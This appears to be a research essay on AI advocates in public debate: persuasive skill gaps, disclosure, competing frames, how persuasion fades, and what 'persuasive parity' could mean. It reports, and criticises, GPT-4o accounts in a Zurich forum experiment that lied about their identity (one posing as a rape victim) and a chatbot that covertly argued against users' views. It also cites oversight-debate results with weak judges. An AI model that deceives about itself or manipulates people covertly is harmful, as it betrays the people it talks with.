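Suppose everyone knows that Advocate A has a study of how much the charge would reduce traffic, and that the result is 0, 10, 20 or 30%. If it is 30%, A will publish it, so residents who hear nothing can rule out 30%. That gives A a reason to publish a result of 20% as well, because otherwise residents would assume something lower. The same reasoning applies to 10%. Residents can then conclude from A's silence that the study found no reduction, and A's speaking skill makes no difference.

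This works only if residents know what A wants and what information it has, and then draw the right conclusion from its silence. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between advocates can make up for a less sophisticated audience if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed. B gains by disclosing the fact that would correct residents if they are too favourable to the charge, and A gains by doing so if they are too hostile.

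#### When silence means incompetence

When one advocate is too weak to refute the other's false claims, scepticism can make matters worse.

Take again B's claim that shops in another city lost a third of their trade, and suppose residents think it is as likely to be true as false. If it is false, a strong opponent would refute it 90% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time. Neither can refute it if it is true. A doesn't refute it. The probability that the claim is true is now:

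0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × chance that A would have missed the error)

If A stays silent, the probability that the charge is false is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, for a strong A and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%, for a weak A. Residents who mistake a weak A for a strong one will be 91% sure that the charge is false when they should be only 67% sure. They reason sensibly about A's silence, but they mistake A's incompetence for evidence against the charge.

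Citizens could correct for a difference in persuasive strength if they knew how strong each advocate was. Asking the advocates would not help much, because AI debaters are overconfident about their chances, as the title of *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* suggests. In a debate with one winner, the two sides' chances must add up to 100%, so they can't both be more likely to win than lose.

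#### How well people use disclosed facts

The Brown debates come fairly close to the conditions Milgrom and Roberts describe. Both AIs had the whole story, argued for opposite verdicts, and were instructed not to invent facts. The judges still did hardly better than chance.

One mystery suggests why disclosure isn't always enough. In a story about a missing diamond necklace, the important physical clue was a set of heel marks in the carpet. The other side pointed out that an innocent colonel had large pockets in which he could have hidden the necklace. Of the judges who explained their verdict, 34 relied mainly on physical evidence, and 29 of them were right. Of the other 16, only 4 were right. The useful clue had come out in the debate, but some judges gave more weight to the pockets. (People who had already settled on the culprit may also have been more likely to mention the clue, so the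 figures don't prove that attending to it made them accurate.)

In the same study, judges gave their verdicts and then said whether they had noticed biased arguing and which side had done it. In debates where one side had a style, 30% of the judges correctly identified that side. Those judges were less likely to choose it (48%, against 63% among the other judges), but their scepticism did not come with greater accuracy (52% correct, against 51%).

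This is what we would expect if people distrust a style but can't tell whether the case behind it is sound. The researchers gave the style to the right side about as often as to the wrong one, so judges who resisted it rejected some true accusations as well as some false ones.

Many people also suspected bias for no reason: 49% of those who read a plain debate reported some bias, nearly as many as the 55% among those who read a debate with a style. Neither familiarity with the particular style nor experience of judging debates gave any protection, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

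Milgrom and Roberts's argument depends on a more exact kind of scepticism, in which the audience asks what an advocate would have disclosed if the facts had favoured it. The Brown questionnaire covered rhetoric, so it doesn't test this kind of scepticism directly. A moderator could perhaps help by asking the question aloud. Before the vote on the road charge, for example, A would have to say whether it had any figures on shop trade, and B whether it had any on air quality. This would help most when an advocate is hiding evidence, and less when it never found any.

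### How large a gap cancels the truth advantage?

A rough calculation puts the effects of truth and skill on the same scale. When two equal AI advocates debated, human judges were right 88% of the time in Khan's story experiment and 57.6% of the time in the main debate condition of the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues. The Elo formula converts a win rate p into points:

Advantage = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

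For 88%, the odds are 0.88/0.12, or 7.33, and the advantage is about 346 points. For 57.6%, the odds are 1.36 and the advantage is about 53 points. Because the final verdict decides who wins, these figures include what the judges knew or guessed beforehand as well as the effect of the debate.

An 8.6-point shift from even odds gives a win rate of 58.6%, or about 60 Elo points. The advantage from style in the Brown experiment was therefore slightly larger than the truth advantage in Carro's condition, and about a sixth of the truth advantage in Khan's.

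The table shows what would happen if the advocate for the wrong answer were the stronger one, assuming that the effects of skill and truth add. Each point of extra skill would then cancel one point of the advantage of arguing for the right answer.

| Skill lead of the advocate for the wrong answer (Elo points) | Judges right, if equal advocates give 88% | Judges right, if equal advocates give 57.6% |
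|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 58% |
| 60 | 84% | 49% |
| 100 | 80% | 43% |
| 200 | 70% | 30% |
| 346 | 50% | 16% |

A lead of 200 points is plausible. In Carro's 2025 tournament, 199 points separated the best of four commercial models from the worst, although the judge was an AI. If people responded as that judge did, the wrong answer would win easily under the conditions in the last column. With verified quotations and trained judges, as in Khan's experiment, most people would still choose the right answer.

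The inputs are uncertain. The confidence interval around the 8.6 points is equivalent to about 20 to 100 Elo points, and the 57.6% comes from only 92 people. Pooling Carro's three groups gives an accuracy of 58.6% after a debate, or a truth advantage of 60 Elo points, which equals the effect of style. It is therefore unclear whether truth or style has the larger effect.

#### Why average accuracy can mislead

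Unequal skill lowers average accuracy only slightly if the stronger advocate is equally likely to be on either side. With a truth advantage of 53 points and a skill gap of 100, judges would be right 71% of the time when the stronger advocate had the correct answer and 43% when it had the wrong one. The average is 57%, almost the same as with equal advocates.

The 100-point gap would harm majority votes much more than individual judgments. If people judged independently after hearing equal advocates, the majority in a large vote would nearly always be right. With the gap, the majority would side with the stronger advocate every time and be right only when that advocate was. Over many such votes, a town's residents would individually answer about as well as before, but their collective decisions would be right only about half the time.

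The side with the weaker factual case may be more likely to have the stronger advocate, because it has a particular reason to pay for a good one, while a group that expects to win on the facts may not bother.

#### Do skill and truth simply add?

There is already evidence against the convenient assumption that skill and truth simply add. If they did, judges would be as accurate after a debate between two weak advocates as after one between two strong advocates, because the skill terms would cancel. But Khan's AI judges were more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, apparently because good debaters make better use of the truth than poor ones do.

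This could make a mismatch worse than the table implies. An advocate with the correct answer but little skill may miss the evidence that makes its answer easier to defend. It would then lose part of the truth advantage, in addition to being less skilled than its opponent. Some human debaters in Michael's study missed such evidence.

However, checkable evidence may limit how much skill helps an advocate defend a false answer. Even a brilliant advocate can't produce a real quotation that isn't in the story. Once an advocate is skilled enough, another 100 points of general debating skill might help it very little. If so, the table is too pessimistic about debates with verified sources.

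The judges' ability matters too. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied debates in which the debaters and the judge were all AI systems. From curves fitted to the results, they estimated an oversight success rate of 51.7% when the debaters' general ability was 400 Elo points above the judge's. Guessing would give 50%. Because this gap is between the judge and the debaters, the result doesn't test unequal advocates. It suggests, though, that the truth advantage can shrink to about 12 Elo points when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. Almost any skill advantage for the advocate arguing the false side would then cancel it.

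An experiment could settle much of this by having lay judges decide debates in all four pairings of a strong or weak model arguing for the correct answer against a strong or weak model arguing for the incorrect one. The two equal pairings would show whether the truth advantage grows with skill, and the two unequal pairings would show how much of it a stronger opponent can cancel. With a skill gap of only 60 points, researchers would need about 520 judges per condition to have a good chance of detecting the fall from 57.6% to 49%. With a gap of 200 points, about 50 per condition would be enough if the effects of skill and truth add together.

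## Do opposing arguments cancel out, and how long does an imbalance last?

Subtracting the effect one advocate has alone from the effect its rival has alone is a risky way to forecast a meeting where both speak. Suppose Advocate A, talking alone with residents, raises average agreement with the road charge from 50 to 62, and Advocate B, also alone, lowers it from 50 to 42. Subtracting the 8-point drop from the 12-point rise gives a forecast of 54 for residents who hear both.

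That forecast assumes B would take 8 points off anyone, but the researchers measured B on people who had not just heard A. In the 2026 conversations run by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. If B speaks second, some of its natural supporters have already changed sides. They may be easy to win back, or they may defend the view they have just adopted.

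B can also rebut A's arguments. If A relied on a pollution figure and B shows that the figure is wrong, A loses any support it gained from the figure. Such rebuttals can be powerful. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections more than reversed the belief changes that an AI had caused. Time can also weaken A's advantage. If A spoke a month earlier, much of its 12-point effect may have faded before B begins.

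A direct test would need four groups of residents: those who hear only A, only B, both, or neither. If the effects add, the shift among people who hear both equals A's shift plus B's (here +12 − 8). Any difference from that sum measures how much the two advocates interfere with each other. No published experiment with AI persuaders appears to include all four groups, so the best evidence comes from older research on political messages written by people.

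### Competing frames

Much of that research concerns frames, which present an issue by emphasising one consideration. For example, the same road charge can be framed as a clean-air measure or as a tax on commuters. Chong and Druckman point out in *Counter-Framing Effects* that success in a campaign depends partly on answering the other side's frames, and that scholars had paid surprisingly little attention to how this works.

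The two political scientists had published a test of competing frames in 2007. Adults and college students gave their opinions on either a plan to manage urban growth or an extremist group's right to hold a rally. For the growth plan, the researchers first had other people rate how effective various frames were, then chose a strong and a weak frame for each side. The strong frames were protecting open space (for the plan) and higher housing costs (against it). The weak ones were building a closer community (for) and doubts about whether voters were competent to decide such matters (against). Participants then saw different combinations of frames, and some combinations repeated one side's frame more often than the other's.

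Two strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled out. When a strong frame met a weak one, opinion moved towards the strong side, even when the weak frame was repeated. A weak frame could also push people further towards the side it was meant to oppose. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it, and competition changed the influence of framing but didn't eliminate it.

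Subtracting one side's effect from the other's therefore gives a reasonable estimate of their combined effect only when the two sides are about equally persuasive, whether or not their arguments are true.

Chong and Druckman's experiment suggests that a campaign can't make up for a poor argument by repeating it. This is consistent with the evidence that AI persuades by making many claims, because an unrestricted AI makes dozens of different claims in a conversation rather than repeating the same one. The experiment doesn't show what happens when one side has thirty arguments and the other has three.

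#### Hearing the two sides weeks apart

In 2010 the same researchers reported experiments in which people met competing frames at different times. One experiment concerned the Patriot Act, the American counter-terrorism law of 2001, which supporters present as protection against attacks and opponents as a threat to civil liberties. Competing frames tended to cancel out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the frames, most people gave more weight to the one they had seen last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. The order and spacing of two evenly matched arguments could therefore decide which had more influence.

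However, people who evaluated each message carefully as it arrived, as the instructions encouraged some participants to do, tended to keep their first opinion and discount the later frame. The work on counter-framing also found that people motivated to form strong opinions tended to defend them when the other side replied.

Freedom to choose information has a similar effect. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, objected that most communication experiments use captive participants, who receive whatever the experimenter gives them. Their own experiment, on health care policy, let people choose their information over time. Early frames then dominated, and people rejected later ones.

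If residents pay little attention to the road charge, the last advocate to reach them may therefore have the advantage. If they care about it and look for their own information, the first one may. (This is separate from speaking order within a single debate, where a few minutes rather than weeks separate the two sides.)

### One chatbot with both arguments

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* comes a little closer to AI advocacy, although only one AI talks to each person. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each student then discussed the question with one of three versions of a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026. The opposing version disagreed with whatever the student argued, the reinforcing version agreed, and the balanced version gave one argument on each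 side.

| Chatbot | People | Changed their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) |
| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) |

Adding the other side's argument appeared to halve the chatbot's influence, but the size of this effect is very uncertain. The opposing and balanced versions differed by 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25, so the true difference could plausibly be as small as 3 points or as large as 53. The difference between the opposing and reinforcing versions falls just short of statistical significance.

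The measure of opinion change is also loose, since a third of the people who used the reinforcing chatbot, which only agreed with them, still changed their opinion. The researchers sorted answers into support, opposition and no clear stance, and counted any move between these categories as a change. Some people presumably wavered because they were thinking about the question for the first time. If about a third would have changed category anyway, the balanced chatbot had no visible effect, as we would expect if its two arguments cancelled out. The study had no group without a chatbot, so this is a guess.

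Even if the arguments cancelled out perfectly here, that would be little evidence about rival advocates. A single model wrote both arguments, with no reason to make one side win, and neither argument answered the other. The chatbot was also instructed to be balanced. In a contest between A and B, the balance depends on how good each advocate is.

A later part of the study by Song's team is more relevant to whether an argument changes how listeners respond to the next speaker. Participants then discussed the same topic with a member of the research team, who followed a script, disagreed with them and gradually moved towards a consensus. Those who had talked with the reinforcing chatbot used agreeing language in 49% of these exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. Open disagreement was about equally rare in all three groups. An advocate's manner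 may therefore affect how politely people receive its rival, though people can agree politely without changing their vote.

#### Who argues back?

When no rival is present, the listener has to supply the objections, and people seem to do this less with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants were told that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, many participants described an AI's position as fixed, so there was little point in trying to change it.

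Hackenburg's team did not tell participants that the advocate was an AI, so its results may understate what an openly artificial advocate could do. The team also notes that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Telling residents that A is a machine may therefore do little to protect them, while a rival that raises the objections they keep to themselves could matter a good deal. However, choosing an exercise routine is a low-stakes decision, and residents who would have to pay the road charge might argue with any advocate, human or AI.

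### What is left months later

Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions only immediately after the conversation, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). In the studies that also measured opinions later, the effects shrank, though not always at the same rate. All of these studies tested an advocate with no opponent.

In the first of their three 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. The longest follow-up is from the 2026 study that compared AI with expert human persuaders. In September 2026, 2,782 of its participants rated the same policy positions again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten).

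| | Immediately (points) | Months later (points) | Margin of error months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lead over the humans, which is the imbalance that matters in a contest, had shrunk by almost three-quarters. On a close question, a lead of 1.5 points on the agreement scale might still change the result.

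These figures also help address the concern that participants in the original experiments might have raised their ratings just to please the researchers, or because they were clicking without much thought. Hackenburg's team argues that such shifts would be unlikely to last for months. The team had also wondered whether AI's persuasive effects would fade faster than those of human persuaders, since opinions formed with less thought tend to be less stable, but found no sign of this.

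Comparing the two follow-ups suggests that most of the effect may fade early, while a small part lasts. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but the later study found about 14% remaining. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

How long persuasion lasts varies between studies. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which a conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later. Perhaps facts that settle a doubt have longer-lasting effects than reasons for preferring one policy, although the follow-ups differ in too many ways to establish this. By contrast, AI had a large advantage in raising money for Save the Children, but when people could donate again about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had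 a detectable effect.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

An advocate can try to make up for a fading effect by returning to the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot over the same period, and one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

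Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes are spread, so it lets us compare results from different scales.) On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

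With groups of about equal size, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of roughly 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that margin, but an effect of 0.034 is so small that the true effect may well be zero. It is also clearly smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

It is less clear what we can infer from the comparison about persuasive skill. The covert chatbot could argue only when a relevant topic came up, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. It may have argued badly, or argued well but rarely. The open conversation also came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade. Kalla concludes that experiments that assign people to openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations.

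For a campaign, this is a reason not to rely on hidden influence. It is less reassuring for a town that invites two AI advocates to a public meeting, because the town itself has arranged the open conversation.

### Does reach matter more than skill?

Kalla's result fits a broader case that attention is the scarce resource. A campaign's average effect on the people it targets is roughly the share it reaches multiplied by its effect on each person reached:

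Average effect = share reached × persuasive effect

Tadepalli reports that in one campaign before the 2026 midterm elections, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the AI's text messages. If everyone who replied moved by 12.9 points (the immediate effect in Hackenburg's follow-up sample), the average effect across all the targeted voters would be 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points. A volunteer who moved listeners by only 4.7 points, but got one household in ten to listen, would average about 0.5 points.

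Differences in reach matter more than differences in persuasiveness because they are much larger. AI was less than three times as persuasive as ordinary online workers, whereas a meeting that holds everyone's attention reaches almost 60 times the share of people that the text campaign did. Hackenburg's team also notes that, for digital content in general, exposure varies far more than persuasiveness per exposure. The conversations it studied lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is a long time to expect from someone who isn't being paid.

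Tadepalli adds evidence from the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. The polls still underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas one might expect Republicans to beat their polls if the advertising had worked. Foreign influence operations also appear to have had limited reach. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

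This evidence has two limits. Most of the $187 million bought advertisements, while the large experimental effects come from conversations. The gap between polls and results also can't isolate the effect of AI, because polls go wrong for many reasons and the party would have had other troubles. The advertising might have helped Republicans slightly in a year when other things went against them. Still, if AI had moved large numbers of voters, there should have been some sign of it, and Tadepalli found none.

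One case from outside the laboratory points the other way. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The AI's accounts apparently ranked around the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. They also lied freely about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, so the experiment is poor evidence for what an honest advocate could do. Unlike people who receive campaign texts, the forum's users had come for an argument.

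### When the organiser supplies the audience

A citizens' assembly, in which a sample of residents meets to study a question and make recommendations, is more like that forum than a text campaign, because its members have agreed to attend and listen. An official voting tool that offered a conversation with an AI advocate for each side would also reach people who had come to hear both. In each setting, the organisers have already done the hard part of campaigning, which is getting people to listen, and have done it equally for both sides.

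That removes much of the case for ignoring skill. If A and B reach the same 100 residents for the same time, only the difference in their persuasive effect matters. In Kalla's study, the people assigned to an open conversation are the closest match to those residents, and their attitudes moved the most. The match is imperfect because no opponent rebutted Kalla's AI, and rebuttal might reduce the 21-point effect considerably.

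The large immediate effects also matter more when people vote before those effects have had much time to fade. An assembly usually votes soon after its last session, and people would presumably use a voting tool mostly in the final days of a campaign. For these decisions, the figure of 12.9 points is a better guide than 1.9.

The schedule can also create an imbalance between equally skilled advocates. Suppose A talks with residents a month before the vote and B talks with them the night before. If A's effect fades as GPT-4o's did, A would need to have been about 2.5 times as persuasive as B to match B's effect by the vote, which is close to the gap between AI and ordinary online workers. But engaged residents might retain what A told them, as the careful participants did in the framing experiments, so the organisers couldn't know in advance which advocate the delay would help.

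A late speaker may also escape correction. If B says the day before the vote that shops in another city lost a third of their trade, A may have no chance to reply before the polls close.

The same tool may treat voters differently. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports on an audit in the last four days before the 2026 midterms. In the audit, 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same questions to their own accounts, including requests for voting advice, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and then off. ChatGPT's answers depended on who was asking. If an official tool remembered its users in this way, two neighbours could hear from advocates of different strength without knowing it.

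The decision may also outlast the persuasion that produced it. Suppose A's greater skill is worth 6 votes in 100 when residents vote, and the charge passes by 53 to 47. If that advantage fades as quickly as AI's lead over human persuaders did, fewer than 2 of the 6 votes would remain ten months later. The charge would still be in force, but residents asked again would reject it by about 51 to 49, assuming nothing else had changed their minds.

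## What could persuasive parity mean?

If a vote goes 53 to 47 because one side had the better advocate, the losers will probably ask for equal advocates next time. The organisers could give both sides the same AI model, look for two models that argue equally well, or arrange the debate so that both sides have the same chance of winning. Each could reasonably be called persuasive parity, but a debate can meet one standard and fail another.

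### Four definitions

Let advocate i argue for the road charge and advocate j against it. In the formula that separates skill from side, the log-odds that a resident votes for the charge are:

skill(i) − skill(j) + t

Here t is the side term, which is positive when the charge is easier to argue for than against.

Input parity means both sides get the same model, time, length and information. Organisers can check it before anyone speaks, because it concerns only what goes into the debate.

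Two advocates have skill parity if each would average half the votes after arguing both sides equally often. Suppose the charge gets a share p of the votes when i defends it against j, and a share q when they swap sides. Advocate i then wins p of the votes in the first meeting and 1 − q in the second, which average one half exactly when p = q. Skill parity therefore means that swapping the advocates would leave the vote unchanged, or skill(i) = skill(j) in the formula.

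Effect parity means that both sides win equally often or move the audience equally far. Winning equally often requires log-odds of zero, so j's skill must exceed i's by t.

A fourth standard is that the outcome should depend on the case and not on who argued it. Swapping or replacing the advocates shouldn't change the vote, and any advantage one side still has should come from its reasons. The side term t is the sum of r, the part that comes from better reasons, and f, the part that comes from anything else, such as a catchy slogan. Under this standard, the log-odds of a vote for the charge should equal r.

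The first of these demands is stricter than skill parity. Two of the models that Costello's team tested on conspiracy theories illustrate the difference. Claude was better at arguing for the theories and Gemini at arguing against them, and adding up the two effects makes them about equally strong overall. But if one simply subtracts the effects, a debate between two copies of Claude would move listeners about 6 points towards the theories, while a debate between two copies of Gemini would move them about 9 points away. Each debate would have both input parity and skill parity, and the choice of model would still decide which side gained. (These models had no opponent, so the figures for a real debate could be quite different.)

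### One debate, four standards

In the earlier worked example the side term was 0.32 in favour of the charge. The standards then give different results:

| Standard | What it requires | Vote for the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Input parity | Two copies of one model under the same conditions | 58% |
| Skill parity | Two equally skilled advocates | 58% |
| Effect parity | An opponent of the charge who is 56 Elo points stronger | 50% |
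| Outcome depends only on the case | No effect from the advocates or from f | Depends on r |

To bring the vote for the charge down from 58% to 50%, the organisers would have to give the other side the stronger advocate. If the advocates then swapped sides, the stronger one would also have the easier position, and it would win about 65% of the vote. It would average about 58% over the two meetings, so the advocates would not have skill parity.

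Skill parity requires a skill gap of zero, while effect parity requires a gap of t, where t is the advantage one side gets from having the easier position to argue. Each definition is consistent by itself, but organisers who promise both can keep that promise only when t is zero.

A looser form of input parity would equalise time, length and information but let each side bring its own model. The two advocates in the worked example were 91 Elo points apart, and the charge would get 70% or 45% of the vote depending on which one defended it.

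The two versions of effect parity also conflict when the audience starts out favouring one side. Suppose 60 of 100 residents support the charge before the debate. If the two sides must win equally often, the organisers should aim for 50 votes. If they must move the audience equally far, the shifts cancel, and perfect parity would just reproduce the opening poll. Individual residents might still learn something, but the result would contain no new information about the charge.

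### Where does the advantage come from?

Whether effect parity is fair depends on why the charge is easier to argue for. Three possible explanations are consistent with a side term of 0.32:

| From better reasons (r) | From anything else (f) | Vote if only the reasons counted | Skill parity | Effect parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0 | 58% | 58% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.32 | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| −0.20 | 0.52 | 45% | 58% | 50% |

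In the first case, there are better reasons for the charge, and effect parity suppresses their influence by giving the other side a stronger advocate. The problem is easiest to see when the right answer is known, as in Khan's story experiment. Judges there usually found the right answer after hearing equal advocates. Effect parity would have required strengthening the advocate for the wrong answer until the judges did no better than guessing.

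In the second case, the advantage comes entirely from something like a slogan or a prejudice, and skill parity leaves it in place. In the third, the opponents have slightly better reasons but the supporters have a much easier story to tell, and neither kind of parity gives the right result.

Residents would vote the same way in all three cases, no matter who argued. With more meetings, the town could estimate t more precisely, but it could not separate t into r and f from the votes, however many it counted.

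Such an advantage often comes from familiarity. Pottle (2024), in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, notes that claims spread most easily when they fit what people already assume. The philosopher James Lindley Wilson calls the result "content-based inequalities", meaning that some claims have more force because of their content, even though the arguments for them are no stronger. Making the advocates equally skilled would not remove these inequalities.

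Pottle's example is the death penalty. Researchers attribute part of its loss of support in the United States to the argument that courts make mistakes and innocent people die. That argument doesn't challenge the assumption that punishment should be retribution, which may help explain why it succeeds where arguments for rehabilitation struggle. It could be persuasive because it is a good reason, because people can accept it without giving up much of what they already believe, or both.

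What belongs in r also depends on the type of question. In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separates decisions that should depend on what people want from those that shouldn't. If a town has money for either a baseball stadium or an ice rink, and the choice should depend on which would get more use, majority preference is good evidence of the right answer. But majority support for capital punishment is no evidence that it is just. The road charge raises both kinds of question. If residents like their streets as they are, that is a legitimate reason to vote against changing them, but it is a bias if it makes them doubt a sound traffic forecast.

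### Should influence be equal at all?

Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether citizens should have equal influence, and their positions favour different kinds of parity.

Dworkin distinguished impact from influence in 1987. A person's impact is the difference they make alone, by casting a vote. Their influence also includes the difference they make by persuading others. Residents with one vote each have equal impact. An AI advocate has no vote, so all its power is influence. Demanding equally persuasive advocates therefore means demanding equal influence, which Dworkin rejected as an ideal.

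Dworkin accepted that equal impact is not enough, since a citizen whom the government censors still has one vote like everyone else. But he thought people rightly resent a Rockefeller's influence because of the unjust wealth behind it. If everyone had a fair share of money, he saw nothing wrong with some people having more influence because they had studied an issue or earned their neighbours' trust. He thought people who care about justice try to persuade others of what they believe is true, and limiting themselves to keep influence equal would be "a pointless minuet of deference". On this view, a gap of 91 Elo points isn't unfair in itself, but it may be unfair if a delivery company's unjust wealth paid for it.

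The best reply, at least for AI, is that this argument protects people who speak from conviction. An AI advocate argues whichever side it is assigned, so limiting its skill doesn't stop anyone from acting on their conscience. The residents who sent it can still speak for themselves. A town also can't correct the distribution of wealth before its next public meeting, so limiting what money can buy there may be the only practical way to act on Dworkin's own objection.

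#### Equal access

Harry Brighouse argued in 1996 for "equal availability of political influence", which requires insulating politics from differences in income and wealth. Availability matters because people who choose not to use their influence have no complaint. If Democrats could get the same AI advocates as Republicans but preferred not to use them, the resulting gap would not be unfair in this sense. Part of the case for equal influence is that inequality amounts to treating some citizens as inferior. Brighouse also described the argument that influence is competitive, meaning that one person can have more only if others have less.

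In *Political Quality* (2000), David Estlund replies that some people have more influence because they offer better reasons, and that no democratic theorist he knows of regrets this. If equal respect allows that inequality, unequal influence can't be disrespectful in itself.

He also distinguishes influence, which is a share of the total, from input, which is an amount. Shares always add up to 100%, but the total amount of argument can grow. Estlund compares a debate in which one side speaks for 60 minutes and the other for 50 with a debate in which each side gets two minutes. The first is unequal, yet a listener would probably learn much more from it. Under Tullock's contest formula, two otherwise level sides would win 54.5% and 45.5% of the time in the longer debate. That is a modest price for about 27 times as much argument. (Estlund isn't recommending unequal time limits. In his example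 both sides may speak for an hour, but one lacks the time or energy to do so.)

Estlund's view still limits unequal influence, because very unequal influence lets powerful people bend decisions in their favour. It also denies that anyone may claim more influence for being wiser than other citizens. By the same reasoning, organisers shouldn't give the more persuasive advocate to the side they think is right.

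The trade-off he describes is less pressing for AI, because a second copy of a strong model costs little. A town can usually give both sides the 60-minute debate. The trade-off returns when one side is stronger because of private data or special training that it won't share, since the town can then make the sides equal only by weakening the stronger one.

#### Equal ability

Jack Knight and James Johnson went further in 1997. According to Fabienne Peter's *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*, their "equal opportunity of influence" requires that differences between people give nobody an unfair advantage or disadvantage. It also requires that citizens have the personal resources to take part effectively, including basic cognitive skills and the ability to work out what they really want.

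By this test, giving both sides the same model may not be enough. GPT-5 lost almost half its persuasive effect when its instructions changed, so a group with equal access to the model still lacks an equal opportunity if it doesn't know how to write good instructions. Knight and Johnson's position therefore supports something closer to skill parity.

Peter replies that both a weak and a strong criterion of equality have problems. A weak criterion covers general resources such as rights and income, and it may ignore large differences in people's ability to use them. A strong criterion covers those abilities, but somebody has to decide in advance which ones matter and what people need to acquire them. Those decisions are controversial, and treating them as preconditions removes them from debate. If equal participation requires a particular kind of schooling, for example, a minority will find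 it harder to object that the schooling is biased. Peter sees this as a reason to prefer the weak criterion, although she grants that it leaves real inequalities.

The road-charge organisers would face the same problem. If opponents of the charge keep telling their advocate to ignore the official traffic forecast, they may need help with their instructions, or they may have good reason to distrust the forecast. An organiser who changes the instructions has taken a side. Organisers might avoid this by treating all such rules as provisional and open to challenge, as Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson propose. That works better for a series of meetings than for a single vote, which needs its rules settled beforehand.

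#### When good reasons go unheard

Lynn Sanders attacked the whole approach in *Against Deliberation* (1997). She argued that appeals to deliberation favour calm, rational, impartial talk, which some citizens are better at than others, and exclude speech that is angry or openly self-interested. Better rules for exchanging reasons don't solve this, because "Some people might be ignored no matter how good their reasons are" (quoted in Levine). People don't state their prejudice as an argument in the discussion, so nobody can refute it there.

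AI advocates could reduce the first problem by giving every group a fluent speaker, but they might make the second harder to see. If residents dismiss night-shift workers' complaints because of who is complaining, that prejudice would remain in the side term even if the two advocates were equally skilled. Turning a worker's anger into a polished policy argument may also remove what neighbours most needed to hear.

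Levine takes Sanders's concerns seriously but replies that privileged people often avoid giving reasons at all. An autocrat can say "Because I said so", and ordinary people have long demanded reasons from elites who would rather not give them. A contest of reasons can therefore help the weaker party.

Siu (2017) also offers an empirical reply in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, a study of five deliberative polls in the United States with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. Studies of juries had found that men and people of higher status talk more. In these polls, men and women spoke about equally, and in the discussions of health care and education, non-white participants averaged 20 minutes each, compared with 13 for white participants. If privileged people had dominated, the groups should have moved towards their opinions. On average, groups moved towards the typical opinion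 of men 51.5% of the time, of higher earners 52.6%, of white people 48.4% and of the highly educated 54.2%. People who talked more did not pull their groups towards their own views either.

These results are reassuring about who had influence, at least in discussions with moderators and time for everyone to speak, although the figure for the highly educated reached 71% in one of the polls. The results are less informative about which ideas get a fair hearing. If all the members of a group, privileged or not, share a prejudice, it can affect the result without anyone moving towards anyone else's position.

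#### Equal citizens or equal positions?

All these arguments concern equality between citizens, whereas a debate with two equal advocates creates equality between positions. The difference is large when one position has few supporters. If 95 residents support the charge and 5 oppose it, giving each side one advocate gives opponents 19 times as much advocacy per person as supporters. That may be sensible, because the majority needs to hear the strongest objections before it decides. But it is justified by helping residents judge the case, and can't be justified by a right to equal influence.

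### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

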